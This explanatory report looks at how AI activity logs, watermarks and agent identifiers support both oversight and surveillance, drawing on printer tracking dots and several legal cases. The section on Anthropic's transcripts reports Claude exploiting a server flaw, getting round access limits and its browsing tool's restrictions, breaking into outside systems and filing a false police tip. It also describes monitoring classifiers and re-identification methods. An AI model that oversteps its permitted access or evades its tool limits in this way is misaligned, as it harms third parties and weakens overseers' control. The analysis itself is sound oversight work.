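# Judging AI transparency mechanisms that enable both oversight and surveillance

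## How one recorded fact can serve both oversight and surveillance

AI transparency mechanisms are technical means of showing what an AI system did, or that it was involved at all. They include activity logs, labels that identify software agents, and hidden patterns in generated text and images. Regulators, researchers and the companies that run AI systems want them so that someone can trace a harmful action or a fake document to its source. The tracing works equally well on people who have done nothing wrong, so an employer or a government can use the same kind of record to find a critic that an investigator uses to find a fraudster. Judging such a mechanism means working out what it links to whom, who can follow the link, and whether the purpose justifies it.

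### Printer tracking dots

This problem predates AI agents. Many colour laser printers cover every page with yellow dots too small and faint for most readers to notice. In 2005, the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), an American digital-rights group, decoded the dots from one line of Xerox printers and reported in *Tiny Dots Show Where and When You Made Your Print* that they carry the printer's serial number and the date and time of printing.

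The tracking dots form a grid of 15 columns and 8 rows, which the printer repeats across the page. They can be seen with a magnifying glass or a blue light. EFF's *DocuColor Tracking Dot Decoding Guide* explains how to read them. Seven positions in a column stand for 64, 32, 16, 8, 4, 2 and 1, and the reader adds up those that hold a dot. The printer fills the eighth position only when needed to make the column's number of dots odd, so an even count means the reader has made a mistake. Each column of the serial number holds two digits. For a printer numbered 00654321, the columns give 00, 65, 43 and 21, and the 65 consists of dots at 64 and 1 plus a check dot in the eighth position.

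The grid does not name anyone, but distributors keep the names of the people who buy printers, EFF explains, so an investigator who has read a serial number can ask the distributor or manufacturer to look up the purchaser. The Dutch national police confirmed in 2004 that they traced printers through the vendor chain. A spokesman said the method had "proven to be successful in the past" but would not describe the successes, according to *Secret code added to most colour prints* (2004), a report by the European digital-rights network EDRi. Anonymous sources linked the inquiry to a gang suspected of forging railway tickets. This evidence makes the benefit credible but does not show how large it is.

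The US Secret Service said it used printers' tracking dots only to investigate counterfeiting. Peter Crean, a research fellow at Xerox, told EFF that the company considered each request separately and identified machines only when the document looked like forged currency. EFF objected that no law required the Secret Service or Xerox to keep to these limits. A political pamphlet from a colour printer carries the same kind of dots as a forged banknote, and the same lookup would identify the printer's buyer.

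The worry became concrete in 2017, when The Intercept, an American news site, published a scan of a top-secret report from the National Security Agency (NSA). Robert Graham, writing on the blog Errata Security (2017), showed how to read the dots in the scan with EFF's decoder. They encoded a printer's serial number and a time, 6:20 on 9 May 2017. Graham argued that the NSA could find out who had printed the pages by matching the dots to its log of all print jobs. The FBI charged Reality Winner, a contractor in Georgia, and several journalists suspected that the dots had led investigators to her.

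Garrick (2017), the FBI agent on the case, described a different route to the source in *Criminal Complaint*. The agency's internal audit found that six people had printed the report, and an audit of their desk computers found e-mail contact with the news outlet for Winner alone. The affidavit does not mention the dots, and EFF thought it quite possible that they played no role. Fortune (2017) also judged the traces on the work computers far more revealing than the dots. The case therefore does not prove that tracking dots exposed a source, but it does show that they could have, since they identified the printer and the minute of printing, and the agency had a log to compare them with. It also shows that a print log and some e-mail records were enough by themselves.

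Linkability is the degree to which someone can recognise that two records concern the same agent or person. Printer tracking dots increase it even without a database. If the dots on two unsigned leaflets encode the same serial number, the leaflets came from the same machine, so someone who collects them can sort them by printer without knowing who printed them. With a sales list or print log, the collector can also trace them to a buyer or an employee. How much the dots reveal therefore depends on other records, which the designer of the dots may not control.

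This one property produces both the benefit and the harm. An officer tracing forged tickets and an official hunting a leaker read the same dots and consult the same kinds of list. They differ only in their reasons, which the dots do not record.

### AI agents and four ways of making them visible

An AI agent is an AI system that takes actions, such as buying or sending messages, with little step-by-step human direction. Kolt's *Governing AI Agents* (2025) describes an early commercial example, OpenAI's Operator, which typed, clicked and scrolled in a web browser to order groceries or book flights. The deployer is the organisation that runs an AI system and offers it to users. The deployer need not have built the system. Microsoft, for example, put OpenAI's models into its own products. Chan, Ezell and colleagues (2024) point out in *Visibility into AI Agents* that a deployer can in principle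 see all of an agent's inputs and outputs because it runs the agent.

Four mechanisms open some of this to others, or preserve it for later.

An activity log is a record of a system's inputs, outputs and actions. If an agent books the wrong flight, the log can help establish whether the user gave a bad instruction or the agent mishandled a good one.

An interaction trace links records from several services through a shared identifier, so that an investigator can reconstruct a chain of actions. For example, a single purchase may leave records with the deployer, the shop and the bank, and the shared identifier lets someone put them in sequence.

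A watermark is a pattern in generated content that a detector with the right key can find. It is the mechanism most similar to the printer dots, although many watermarks reveal much less than a serial number. Content credentials serve a related purpose openly, using signed metadata attached to a file to state how someone made or edited it.

An agent identifier is a label that shows others that an AI agent is acting, or which agent it is. Chan and colleagues treat it as a generalisation of the watermark because it can accompany any agent output, including a request to another company's service.

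### Why visibility into agents may be visibility into people

Accountability means that others can require someone to explain an action and answer for it. Agents make this harder because they can take several consequential steps in quick succession before any human notices, and can hand part of the work to other agents that they start themselves. Chan and colleagues use the term "visibility" for the missing information about who uses agents, and where, why and how they use them.

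The paper argues first from the risks of AI agents. If someone uses an agent to run a scam, an enforcement body has to find that user. If a company leaves recruitment to an agent for years, bias in its choices may become apparent only when somebody compares hiring across many companies. Agents that trade with one another may set off feedback loops like those automated trading produced in the 2010 "flash crash", and nobody can study such a loop by watching one agent. The paper also draws on older arrangements for delegated work. Employers review their staff, shareholders commission audits, and citizens file freedom-of-information requests because people who delegate cannot otherwise tell what their delegates are doing.

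This argument rests on expected risks and analogies. Chan and colleagues tested no mechanism, and they call for more research rather than immediate adoption. The analogies are also weaker than they look in one respect, because an audit of a company's managers examines only what they did in their jobs. When an agent handles its user's shopping, messages and travel, a full record of its week comes close to a record of the user's week.

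Surveillance means observing or profiling people in ways that give others power over them. Chan and colleagues themselves warn that if agents come to stand in for people across many activities, information about the agents "might be tantamount to information about the users". They add that agents may be easier to monitor than people, because so much of the agents' activity passes through a deployer, and that governments or deployers could abuse this position. A few companies also dominate the supply of computing power, so watching their customers would amount to watching much of society.

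The risk of surveillance depends on what the agent does. An agent that books medical appointments and drafts letters to a lawyer reveals a great deal about someone's private life, while one that reconciles a wholesaler's invoices reveals little, even if their logs have an identical format. Even a deployer with no malicious intent, which keeps detailed logs only to repair faults, holds material that it or anyone who later obtains the logs could use to profile its users.

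### Four levels of attribution

Mechanisms differ in how specific a link they make. The table sets out four levels of attribution, with the equivalent for a printed page.

| Level | AI example | Printed page |
|---|---|---|
| AI was involved | A notice that a chatbot is replying | A colour laser printer made the page |
| Which provider | A watermark that one company's models share | The make or class of printer |
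| Which agent | An identifier unique to one running agent | The serial number |
| Which user | The account holder behind the agent | The buyer, or the employee who pressed "print" |

Different purposes need different levels of detail, as examples from Chan and colleagues show. Someone who wants to know whether they are talking to a machine needs only the lowest level. A regulator who receives reports of a scam needs to know which agent was responsible, so that its deployer can investigate or shut it down. The regulator can find this out without learning who the user is. The US commodity trading regulator does collect the identities of traders above a certain volume, because it has to add up each trader's positions across several accounts and brokers.

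The levels describe only what a record reveals by itself, but an identifier that stays with one person's agent for months will point to that person as soon as one shop links it to a delivery address.

### Lowering the level by one step

Lowering the level of attribution by one step can show whether a conflict between oversight and surveillance is avoidable. If the benefit and the harm both fall, the conflict is real, and somebody has to choose between keeping the benefit and reducing the harm. If only the harm falls, it came from a design choice that the designer can change. This test is original analysis and is not based on a published study.

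Printer dots identify the individual machine, but a less specific mark could identify only the class of printer. In *Automatic Counterfeit Protection System Code Classification*, van Beusekom, Schreyer and Breuel describe software that identifies the class by measuring the distance at which the dot pattern repeats, without reading the code itself. On 67 scanned test pages, it got the vertical distance right 61 times, or 91%. They argue that the class is often enough. A firm that processes invoices could notice that a regular supplier's bill had suddenly come from a different kind of printer, and an examiner could rule out a suspected printer whose class did not match. Neither task requires the serial number, so a mark that gave only the class would be sufficient and would expose far less about everyone else who prints.

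Finding a forger, by contrast, requires identifying the owner of a particular machine. To do that, van Beusekom and colleagues explain, an examiner must extract the full code and send it to the manufacturer, which checks its database. A mark that showed only the class of printer would leave the police with every buyer of that class to consider, and would usually leave the official hunting a leaker with every employee who had used one. Limiting the mark in this way would reduce both the benefit and the harm, so for this purpose the conflict is real. Because the dots pass the test for one purpose but not for another, a verdict on "tracking dots" in general would mean little.

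Recording less detail does not always protect people. Six employees printed the report in the Winner case. If each had used a different class of printer, the class alone would have identified who printed the leaked copy.

The procedure also works on a single detail, such as the time of printing. Suppose the printer encoded its serial number in the dots but left out the time. The lookup in the sales records would still work, since it uses only the serial number, and little would change for a printer at home. At a shared printer, however, the time narrows many users down to a few. EFF took its first samples from copy shops, where a forger and a pamphleteer might use the same machine on the same afternoon. Leaving out the time would make both of them harder to find.

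Some alternatives fall outside this scale. Graham notes on Errata Security that printers also recognise a faint pattern on banknotes, which stops people from copying money. This safeguard does not link any page to a person. It cannot help with forged documents that lack the pattern, and the Dutch police statement does not establish how much the dots add to it against counterfeit currency. Rules on use are another alternative. If a law had bound Xerox and the Secret Service to the practice they described, the serial number could have stayed on the page with much less danger to pamphleteers.

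### The order of an assessment

The dots suggest an order for assessing AI mechanisms too. An assessor first establishes what the mechanism records, at which level, and which other records someone could link to it. Privacy arguments that skip this step tend to address a mechanism that nobody has built. The assessor then tests the resulting flows of information against contextual integrity, the theory that a flow respects privacy when it follows the norms of the setting the information came from. Value-sensitive design, a method that identifies affected people and builds their values into technical choices, helps the assessor find who gains and who loses, including people who have never used the system.

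Once the assessor has established the links, flows and people involved, they can decide whether the mechanism is justified for a stated purpose, and at what level. Approval comes with limits on who may use the records and for what, and with periodic reviews, because mechanisms spread and change after they are introduced. By 2017, for example, EFF thought it likely that all recent colour laser printers carried some kind of tracking code, including models on which it had found no dots.

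## Establishing what activity logs record and who can obtain them

An activity log can range from a list of error codes to a full transcript of a user's dealings with an AI agent. Deployers choose what to store, so an assessor has to check which fields a log contains. A full log holds the user's prompts (the instructions given to the agent), the agent's replies, and its tool calls, which are requests to other software such as a calendar or a booking site. It also holds the results of those requests, the files the agent opened, the approvals it obtained, the time of each step, and account data such as an e-mail address and a payment card.

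Some of the text in activity logs comes from people who never dealt with the agent. Chan and colleagues treat any data that informs an agent's actions as an input, whether it comes from the user, a website or another agent. If a user asks an agent to summarize an inbox, the inputs include what every correspondent wrote. Chan and colleagues note that a deployer may choose not to store inputs, to respect users' privacy. A clinic or shop that the agent contacts sees only its own part of the exchange.

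### One entry from a medical booking

Suppose a user asks an agent to book a hospital appointment for a parent. The entry below is invented.

| Field | Recorded value | What it proves | What it discloses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time | Thursday 12 November 2026, 09:14 | When the request arrived | When the user was awake and online |
| Account | u-48213 | Which account gave the instruction | The user's name, through the e-mail address and card on file |
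| Prompt | "Book Mum in at the memory clinic next week. Not Tuesday, I'm on nights." | What the user asked for, including the excluded day | The mother's possible illness and the user's shifts |
| File read | Letter from the family doctor (full text) | Where the agent found the patient's details | The mother's name, date of birth and symptoms, and the doctor's opinion of them |
| Tool call | Book M. Hale, Wednesday 18 November, 14:30. Note: "lives alone, needs transport" | What the agent sent to the clinic | Where the mother will be, and that her home will be empty |
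| Tool result | Confirmed, reference 7731, Dr Osei | That the clinic's system accepted the booking | When a named doctor is at work |
| Approval | "Confirm" pressed at 09:16 | That someone using the account accepted the slot | Little beyond the time |
| Reply | "Done. She's booked in for Wednesday at 14:30." | What the agent told the user | The appointment again |

The entry would settle most disputes about the booking. If the agent had chosen Tuesday, the prompt and the tool call would show the mistake, and the approval would show that the user had a chance to catch it. The entry also shows that the agent told the clinic that the mother lives alone, which the user may not know because the agent's reply did not mention it. Nobody on the user's side could find that out without a stored tool call.

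Pressing "Confirm" shows only that someone had access to the account, not who it was. The deployer also wrote the log and could have altered it, so it matters that reference 7731 can be checked against the clinic's own copy of the booking.

Most of the sensitive material concerns the mother, who has never used the agent and may not know that it exists. The doctor's letter is the most sensitive item. Instead of storing its text, the deployer could store a hash, a short code computed from a file's contents. The same file always produces the same hash, so if the user later supplied the letter, an investigator could confirm that the agent had read that version. A hash would protect the prompt much less well, because someone could hash many likely sentences and look for a match.

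### What Anthropic found in its own transcripts

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) provides good evidence that logs help investigators. It describes unintended actions by Claude, the company's AI model, during tests and staff use. Claude exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server and submitted a sensitive form on a real website. It also worked around restrictions on data that required a fee or an access token, and used link-shortening services to evade the limits of its own browsing tool. Some of the websites belonged to US federal, state and local agencies. Anthropic judged the real-world impact minimal and notified each agency.

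The Philadelphia police were one of the bodies affected. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that on 18 July 2026 a model called Claude Haiku 4.5 was inventing example tasks for randomly selected web pages and carrying them out. One page belonged to a police site about unsolved murders, and the model filled in the form there, indicating that it might have information about a killing. The police did not know about this until Anthropic told them, which CBS News' *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"* (2026) dates to 7 October. They then searched the site's tip records and found the submission, which had been marked as spam and had never reached an officer.

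Reconstructing the event required records from both Anthropic and the police. Anthropic could trace the tip to a model and the task that had prompted it, but could not see how far the tip had travelled. The police could establish that, but they had held the false tip in their files for 81 days without knowing that a machine had written it.

Landymore (2026) reported in *Police Furious After an Anthropic AI Model Submitted a Bogus Tip* that the department complained about the delay. The press accounts give the dates of the tip and the warning, but not the day Anthropic first noticed the transcript, so the 81-day delay could be due mainly to slow detection or to slow reporting.

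An earlier inquiry shows that a company can hold a record for months without knowing what is in it. In July, Anthropic searched about 141,000 transcripts of cybersecurity tests and found three incidents in which Claude had broken into real outside systems. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) explains that the search, which an AI agent ran to save time, missed a set of transcripts. Staff found these in August while gathering material for METR, an outside evaluator, and discovered a fourth incident in them. The incident dated from January, so the evidence had been stored for about seven months.

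Anthropic then widened the search to roughly 481 million transcripts. Software flagged 9.2 million of them, about 2%, for signs of internet access such as web addresses, and Claude reviewed those. The scan found the four known incidents again and no others as serious. Recovering the known cases is some evidence that the method works, but it cannot show how many unknown cases the method would miss.

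Searching stored records can only find harm that has already happened. By the end of August, Anthropic had also built a classifier, a program that sorts events into categories, to watch some tests as they run. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* says that the classifier blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a human when a model aggressively probes its test environment or unexpectedly gains internet access. A model that fills in a form on a page it was supposed to visit does neither, so the classifier might well have let the Philadelphia tip through.

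Anthropic's experience is a strong argument for keeping logs of tests. It offers less evidence about consumer logs, because the 481 million transcripts came largely from tests and training environments, where few people's privacy is at stake. Finding the false tip required a record of which site the model had visited and what it had sent there, but not a customer's name, so a log kept for this purpose could omit names.

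### Twenty million conversations in a copyright case

ChatGPT's logs contain many details of users' private lives, and people who took no part in those conversations have obtained millions of them. The New York Times sued Microsoft and OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, in December 2023 for using its journalism to build AI products. The courts later combined a dozen similar cases under Judge Sidney Stein in Manhattan (Hendrix, 2026, *Friends of the Court Flock to the OpenAI Copyright Fight*). The publishers wanted the logs to see how often ChatGPT reproduced their articles.

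The dispute began in May 2025, when Magistrate Judge Ona Wang, who supervises the exchange of evidence, ordered OpenAI to keep output logs that it would otherwise have deleted. OpenAI's *Reporting the facts about the New York Times' lawsuit* objects that the publishers' demand covered even chats that users had deleted, and that those users had nothing to do with the case. The duty to keep new logs ended that September. While it lasted, users who deleted a chat could not rely on it being gone, whatever the company's normal policy.

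The publishers also wanted to read the logs. OpenAI says the Times first asked for 1.4 billion conversations. In July 2025 the plaintiffs asked the court for 120 million, and OpenAI offered a sample of 20 million, from which its software would remove names and other identifying details. In October OpenAI instead proposed to search the sample itself and hand over only the conversations that involved the plaintiffs' works.

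On 7 November 2025, Judge Wang ordered OpenAI to produce all 20 million ChatGPT logs. According to Data Privacy and Security Insider's *When Chats Become Evidence* (2026), she reasoned that conversations unrelated to the plaintiffs' articles could still bear on OpenAI's defence of fair use, the American doctrine that permits some copying without a licence. She accepted that users had sincere privacy interests but thought three safeguards sufficient: the cut from tens of billions of stored logs to 20 million, the removal of identifying details, and a protective order restricting what the parties could do with the material. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Again Fails to Halt Disclosure of 20 Million ChatGPT Logs* (2025) reported that in December she refused to reconsider, saying OpenAI had not shown how users' privacy was at risk under those conditions.

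Judge Stein upheld the orders in January 2026. OpenAI had relied on an earlier case about secretly recorded telephone calls, but he found the comparison weak because ChatGPT users had voluntarily submitted their messages to the company. He also held that no legal authority required the court to choose the least burdensome way of producing evidence.

The point about voluntary disclosure is reasonable for someone who typed a question about their own taxes, but not for the mother in the booking example, who gave nothing to OpenAI or any similar company. Users also could not argue the point themselves. *Judge Orders OpenAI To Give Lawyers 20 Million Private Chats* quotes OpenAI as writing that they had "no opportunity to defend their information from disclosure".

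OpenAI proposed to run the searches itself, but Data Privacy and Security Insider points out that when one party controls the search tool and decides what counts as a match, the other cannot check whether the results are complete. Letting an accused company select the evidence is a poor way to hold it accountable, even if its concern for privacy is sincere.

According to the law firm Anderson Kill, the sample covers chats from December 2022 to November 2024 and leaves out temporary chats, deleted chats and those of business customers. The firm adds that it remains unclear how well the chats were de-identified. OpenAI says it complied under tight access controls, designed to stop the Times from copying or printing material that is not directly relevant.

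A court can also order more logs later than it first required. On 9 March 2026, Judge Wang ordered OpenAI to produce another 88 million logs. Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President’s Diary in IP Suit* (2026) reported that these dated from before the company introduced a filter against reproducing protected books and articles. Whitford and Rubenfeld (2026), in *OpenAI must produce millions more ChatGPT conversations in US copyright cases*, describe the conversations as "recently discovered" and say that the parties still had to discuss privacy protections. The two orders together cover 108 million conversations, close to the 120 million that the plaintiffs first sought.

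OpenAI has used the chat logs it fought to withhold as evidence in its own favor. In October 2026, it told the court that its expert had found 24 verbatim outputs in the 20 million chats, according to PayAuthors' *OpenAI opposes the news publishers' summary-judgment motion* (2026). That is fewer than one per 800,000 chats. The count comes from one side and depends heavily on what the expert treated as verbatim, but nobody could have made or challenged it without a broad sample. Law360's *OpenAI Accused Of Hiding Evidence In NYT Copyright Fight* reported that the publishers have asked for sanctions, accusing OpenAI of deleting conversation logs and hiding its search tools.

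The main question, fair use, remains open. Both sides asked Judge Stein in September 2026 to decide it without a trial, and Hendrix wrote on 11 November that he would take it up soon. He had just accepted 56 briefs from outside groups.

### When the police ask

Police can obtain conversations with a warrant. In October 2025, Forbes reported that US Homeland Security agents had used one to ask OpenAI to identify a ChatGPT user from the text of some prompts. The agents were working undercover on a child-abuse site, where a suspect had mentioned using ChatGPT and repeated some harmless exchanges with it. Investigators seeking messages normally name an account and request its contents. Identifying an account from the text of its prompts, as the agents wanted here, is possible only if the company keeps that text and can search it.

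The agents appear to have identified their suspect by other means, so the case does not show that they needed the log. A single warrant is also no evidence of how often such requests occur. OpenAI publishes periodic counts of government requests for user data, and an assessor should ask any deployer for the same figures, including how many requests it refused.

An official who suspects that the writer of an anonymous pamphlet used a chatbot could likewise ask which account produced a particular sentence. Unlike the printer lookup, this search needs no code on the page.

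### Why removing names is not enough

De-identification software typically masks names, addresses, phone numbers and similar details. In the booking entry, it would remove "M. Hale" and "Dr Osei", but it might well leave the information that someone works nights and has a mother with a memory clinic appointment at half past two on a particular Wednesday.

Re-identification means working out whom such a record concerns by narrowing down the candidates. Suppose the clinic serves a town of 60,000 adults, of whom one in 20, or 3,000, work nights. If one night worker in 500 has a parent with an appointment at the clinic that week, six people remain, and a neighbour who saw the mother leave on Wednesday afternoon can identify the right one. The figures are invented and the calculation assumes the two facts are independent, but the example shows how quickly ordinary details can isolate one person.

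Strangers used to find it harder than neighbours did to learn about a person, because someone had to do the searching. In *AI Agents Enable Mass Profiling*, Paleka, Lermen and colleagues (2026) measured how much AI has reduced that work. They built an agent that compiles a dossier on a named person from sources anyone can query online. They did not give it chatbot logs. Antipov (2026), in *Интернет помнит всё, а ИИ знает, где искать. Эпоха цифровой анонимности заканчивается*, a Russian report on the study, adds that the sources included commercial databases and services that search past data leaks.

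To compare the agent with people, the researchers hired three professional investigators at an average of $72 an hour. The investigators and the agent answered 88 questions about the families, relationships and homes of seven consenting volunteers. The investigators, who could use their usual tools and AI services, worked for about four hours and got 55% right, at an average cost of $284 per investigation. The agent reached the same score for $16. With $70 to spend, it got 78% right, including 15 questions that no investigator got right.

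The study shows that online searching, the part of an investigation that scales to thousands of people, has become very cheap. It does not show that software has overtaken detectives in general, because it covered only seven subjects and the investigators could not interview witnesses or visit places.

In a larger part of the study, volunteers judged their own dossiers. The agent wrote about 140, at roughly $100 each, and 89 people read theirs in full and answered questions. On average, they rated the accuracy at 8.2 out of 10, and their median estimate of the time a person would have needed for the same work was 30 hours. The agent worked out one volunteer's home address from a family e-mail domain that abbreviated the street name and house number. The volunteer did not think the address was recorded anywhere online.

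Nearly all volunteers (97%) also found at least one mistake. In a close check of 20 dossiers, about 3% of the statements were false. The agent mistook a family cat with a Facebook page for a volunteer's sister, and wrongly accused another volunteer of exaggerating their achievements. Such errors add to the danger because a reader who has confirmed several surprising facts is likely to believe a false one too.

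Planting false clues did not help much either. According to 爱范儿's *AI 已经能开盒所有人* (2026), a Chinese account of the study, the researchers planted some online for one volunteer, including an altered birth year and an invented girlfriend thanked in a paper. The agent wrote in its dossier that the person was deliberately using light obfuscation. Only the invented girlfriend had any effect, raising the cost of the search by 5%.

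This research starts with a name and finds facts about the person. *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, which Paleka also co-wrote, tests the reverse, which is what someone would have to do to identify the person behind a de-identified log. A language model extracts identifying details from what someone has written, a search finds people with similar details, and a model then compares the best candidates. One test used interviews with professionals about their use of AI, which resemble chat logs because Anthropic's chatbot conducted them. CyberScoop reported that the system correctly identified 9 of 125 people, or about 7%.

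The method succeeded much more often when people had also written elsewhere under another account. It correctly matched about two-thirds of users, compared with fewer than 1% for an older technique, according to The Decoder. The researchers extrapolated that it could still succeed in 35 to 45% of cases among a million candidates.

Search histories offer a comparison with real logs. The EU's Digital Markets Act requires Google to share anonymised search data with competitors, and *A Critical Appraisal and Motivated Intruder Test of A Search Dataset Anonymised* (2026) reports a test of whether a determined outsider could identify people in such data. The testers used up to six months of searches from six countries. They re-identified people, and each success took too little effort to deter an intruder. They had targeted people with detailed public biographies, such as lawyers, so they warn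 that the risk for others may be lower. Alphabet, Google's parent company, judged whether the matches were correct.

None of these rates can be applied directly to the ChatGPT sample, because its conversations range from one-line questions to long confessions and many users have little public writing to match. But even if only one conversation in a thousand pointed to its author, that would be 20,000 conversations. Keeping those people anonymous therefore depends heavily on the protective order and the controls on copying. The same files, with the same names removed, would be far more dangerous on an open website.

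### What European law says about keeping and deleting

Article 12 of the EU's AI Act requires high-risk systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The Act's high-risk category includes software that screens job applicants or decides which emergency patients to treat first. The logs must help people identify risks and monitor how the system works in use. The Act lists specific fields only for remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces at a distance. Those logs must show when each use began and ended, which database the system searched, what input produced a match, and who checked the result.

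Article 19 requires the provider, the company that develops a high-risk system or sells it under its own name, to keep the logs under its control for at least six months. Article 26(6) puts the same duty on deployers, the organisations that use a system in their work, such as hospitals. Both articles also require the period to suit the system's purpose, and both allow other law, particularly data protection law, to set a different rule.

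These duties do not apply yet. They were due in August 2026 for most high-risk systems, but the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to EU digital law, moved the date to 2 December 2027. For AI built into products already covered by EU safety law, such as medical devices and lifts, the date is now 2 August 2028.

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), by contrast, allows an organisation to collect only the personal data that its purpose requires, and to keep it in identifiable form no longer than necessary. People can ask for erasure, although an organisation may refuse if the law obliges it to keep the data or if it needs them for a legal claim. A recruiter using a high-risk system could therefore keep a rejected applicant's log for the six months the AI Act requires, but would need a separate reason to keep it longer. European courts have also ruled against blanket retention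 of telephone and internet data.

An agent that only books appointments would usually fall outside the AI Act's high-risk class, so the Act would set no minimum retention period for the invented entry. The GDPR's limits would still apply in full, and they would be stricter than usual because the entry contains health data and the user cannot simply consent on the mother's behalf.

A deployer might hope to avoid these limits by making its logs anonymous, since the GDPR does not cover anonymous data. Under the regulation's preamble, data is anonymous only if no one is reasonably likely to identify the person, given the cost, the time needed and the technology available. If the cost of an investigation falls from $284 to $16, as in Paleka and colleagues' results, logs that a company once had good reason to call anonymous may become personal data again, even if the logs have not changed.

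### Questions to ask of a log

An assessor should ask for a sample log entry in the real format, filled with invented data, because privacy policies rarely list the fields that a log records. The assessor can then ask the deployer the following questions.

1. Which fields does the log hold, and which of them does the stated purpose need? Can a hash or a category replace any full text?
2. Whose information does it contain besides the user's, and do those people know?
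3. Who wrote the entry, who could alter it, and does anyone else hold a record to check it against?
4. Who searches the log, for what, and how soon after an event? How many known incidents did the last search miss?
5. Can staff search all accounts for a phrase, and who has to approve such a search?
6. Who outside the company has asked for records, under what legal power, and how often did the company refuse?
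7. What happens to an entry when the user deletes the conversation, and what could override that deletion?
8. If the deployer calls the log anonymous, who tried to re-identify people in it, with which tools, and when?
9. Can someone match the entry to records that a clinic, shop or bank holds about the same event?

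## Establishing what agent identifiers and interaction traces link together

An activity log stays with the company that wrote it unless someone else obtains it. An agent identifier travels with the agent, so every shop, bank or clinic it deals with can keep a copy. An interaction trace is meant to let someone link those copies. An assessor therefore has to ask who receives the identifier and what other information comes with it.

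### Three choices in the design of an identifier

According to Chan and colleagues, the designer of an agent identifier chooses which outputs carry it, who can see it, and how specific it is.

Which outputs should carry an identifier depends partly on their format and content. An image can hold a watermark, while a request to another company's software can carry a header, which is a line of extra information sent with the request. Chan and colleagues suggest that purchases may merit an identifier, and that requests for computing power may merit one only above a certain amount. Suppose an agent compares prices at twenty shops and buys from one. Only that shop receives the identifier if it is attached just to purchases, but all twenty receive it if it is attached to every request, including shops where the user looked at something and decided against it.

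In a payment, the designer could show the identifier to the bank, the seller, the company that runs the bank's software interface, or any combination of them. Some of these parties, such as online shops that must authenticate their customers, may need to see it to meet existing duties. A seller that only wants to be paid could rely on the bank's confirmation without seeing the identifier.

A more specific identifier allows more precise attribution. An identifier for a particular agent makes incidents easier to report and investigate. However, anyone could copy a plain label, so Chan and colleagues think unique identifiers may need cryptographic protection, like the methods used to prove that software is genuine.

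A designer can decide separately whether an agent's identifier is unique, who sees it, and when. A unique identifier that only a bank sees, and only on large transfers, exposes far less than the same identifier sent to every website the agent visits.

Some forms of oversight need identifiers that are both specific and widely visible. Chan and colleagues propose that monitoring software could use such identifiers to track which agents deal with one another and raise an alarm if, for example, the agents' prices start to move together, a possible sign of collusion. But the agents in this example set prices for businesses, so a regulator could require identifiers for them without requiring any for a household's shopping agent.

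Identifiers also work only if someone attaches them. Deployers can do so, but people can also download some agents and run them on their own or rented computers. Chan and colleagues warn that a malicious user might do this to avoid detection, so a voluntary scheme would cover honest users best. Services could refuse all requests without an identifier, but that would also shut out people with good reasons not to use one. Even without an identifier, a website can often work out which AI model is driving a browser from how it behaves on the page.

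### What an agent card adds

An identifier can be just a number. An agent card is further information attached to it, and the contents Chan and colleagues describe vary greatly in how much they reveal about the user.

A card can describe the underlying AI system, including its test results, past incidents and training data. A service could use this information to turn away agents that don't meet its security standards. The description reveals almost nothing about the user, because it is the same for everyone who uses that system.

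The card can also describe the particular agent: whether a person or another agent started it, which tools it can use, what permissions it has, and what goals its user has given it. Goals are much more sensitive than test results. A law firm may need to know that an agent can handle confidential documents securely, but a card that listed the goal as "compare divorce lawyers" would reveal the user's marital problems to every firm the agent contacted.

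Finally, a card can name the people and companies involved. Chan and colleagues list the user, the developers, the supplier of computing power and other humans the agent has interacted with. Naming them would help establish whom to hold accountable for harm, but it would also put people on the card who never chose to use an agent, such as the mother in the hospital booking.

Chan and colleagues accept that a fuller card is more intrusive and takes more expertise to analyse, and suggest requiring more detail for riskier activities. That is sensible, but it doesn't settle who should see which part. A regulator investigating a scam could use the identifier to look up a full card held by the deployer, while a shop would receive only the lines about security.

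### Software, instance, person and authority

Discussions of "agent identity" often conflate four different things. For comparison, when a courier collects a parcel, the uniform shows which company the courier works for, a staff number shows which courier this is, the customer's name shows whom the courier is collecting for, and the collection slip shows that the courier may take the parcel. A clerk could hand it over after checking only the slip.

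For an AI agent, the uniform corresponds to the identity of the software, such as a particular company's travel-booking agent. The staff number corresponds to the running instance, one copy of that software working on one task. Thousands of instances may be running at once, and an instance may start others to do part of its work. Identifying the software and the instance doesn't establish whom the instance acts for, or what it is authorized to do, on which service and until when.

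In *What Exactly Are We Identifying When We Identify an AI Agent?*, Flanagan (2026) writes that the field has been imprecise about whether an identifier refers to a piece of software or to one instance of it. Flanagan describes a discussion at a November 2026 meeting of the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops many of the internet's technical standards. Participants examined what client identifiers assume in OAuth, a widely used standard for letting one program act on someone's account with another.

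What an agent identifier refers to affects the user's privacy. If it refers only to the software, a service learns only that the request came from one of perhaps a million users. An identifier for an instance that runs for ten minutes links the requests made for a single task. If the instance runs for a year on one person's behalf, its identifier works much like that person's name.

### Proving authority without naming the person

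Flanagan points out that an agent can establish its authority to act without necessarily revealing who gave it that authority. The usual method is a token, a small signed file. The user logs in to an authorisation service and approves a task, and the service issues a token that lists what the agent may do. The agent then presents the token to another service, which can check the signature, permission and expiry time without knowing the user's name.

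*An Architecture for Auditing Agent Delegation and Interactions* (Kühlewind and Birkholz, 2026) includes a sample token. It records who issued it, that it belongs to agent-42, that it is for the calendar service, and that it permits writing to the calendar until 11:00 on 14 May 2026. A separate part, included for auditing, adds a trace identifier and a chain of two names, user-123 and agent-42. The user therefore appears only in the part of this token that supports oversight.

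A real calendar service would still need some account reference to change the right calendar, and an airline has to put a passenger's name on a ticket. The advantage is greater for services that need only a yes or no. For example, a newspaper's website has to check that the agent's user has a valid subscription, but it doesn't need to identify the subscriber.

A token without a name can still be linkable. Its issuer may know which account approved the task. Protection against theft can create another link. A thief could use a stolen token if possession were enough, so Kühlewind and Birkholz bind an agent's credential to a secret key that the agent generates and keeps. If the agent uses the same key everywhere, services can match their records by the key. Kühlewind and Birkholz expect credentials to be short-lived, but that helps prevent matching only if the agent also changes its key. Anonymous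 credentials are designed to avoid this problem by letting someone prove a permission without leaving a reusable identifier.

### How the records fit together

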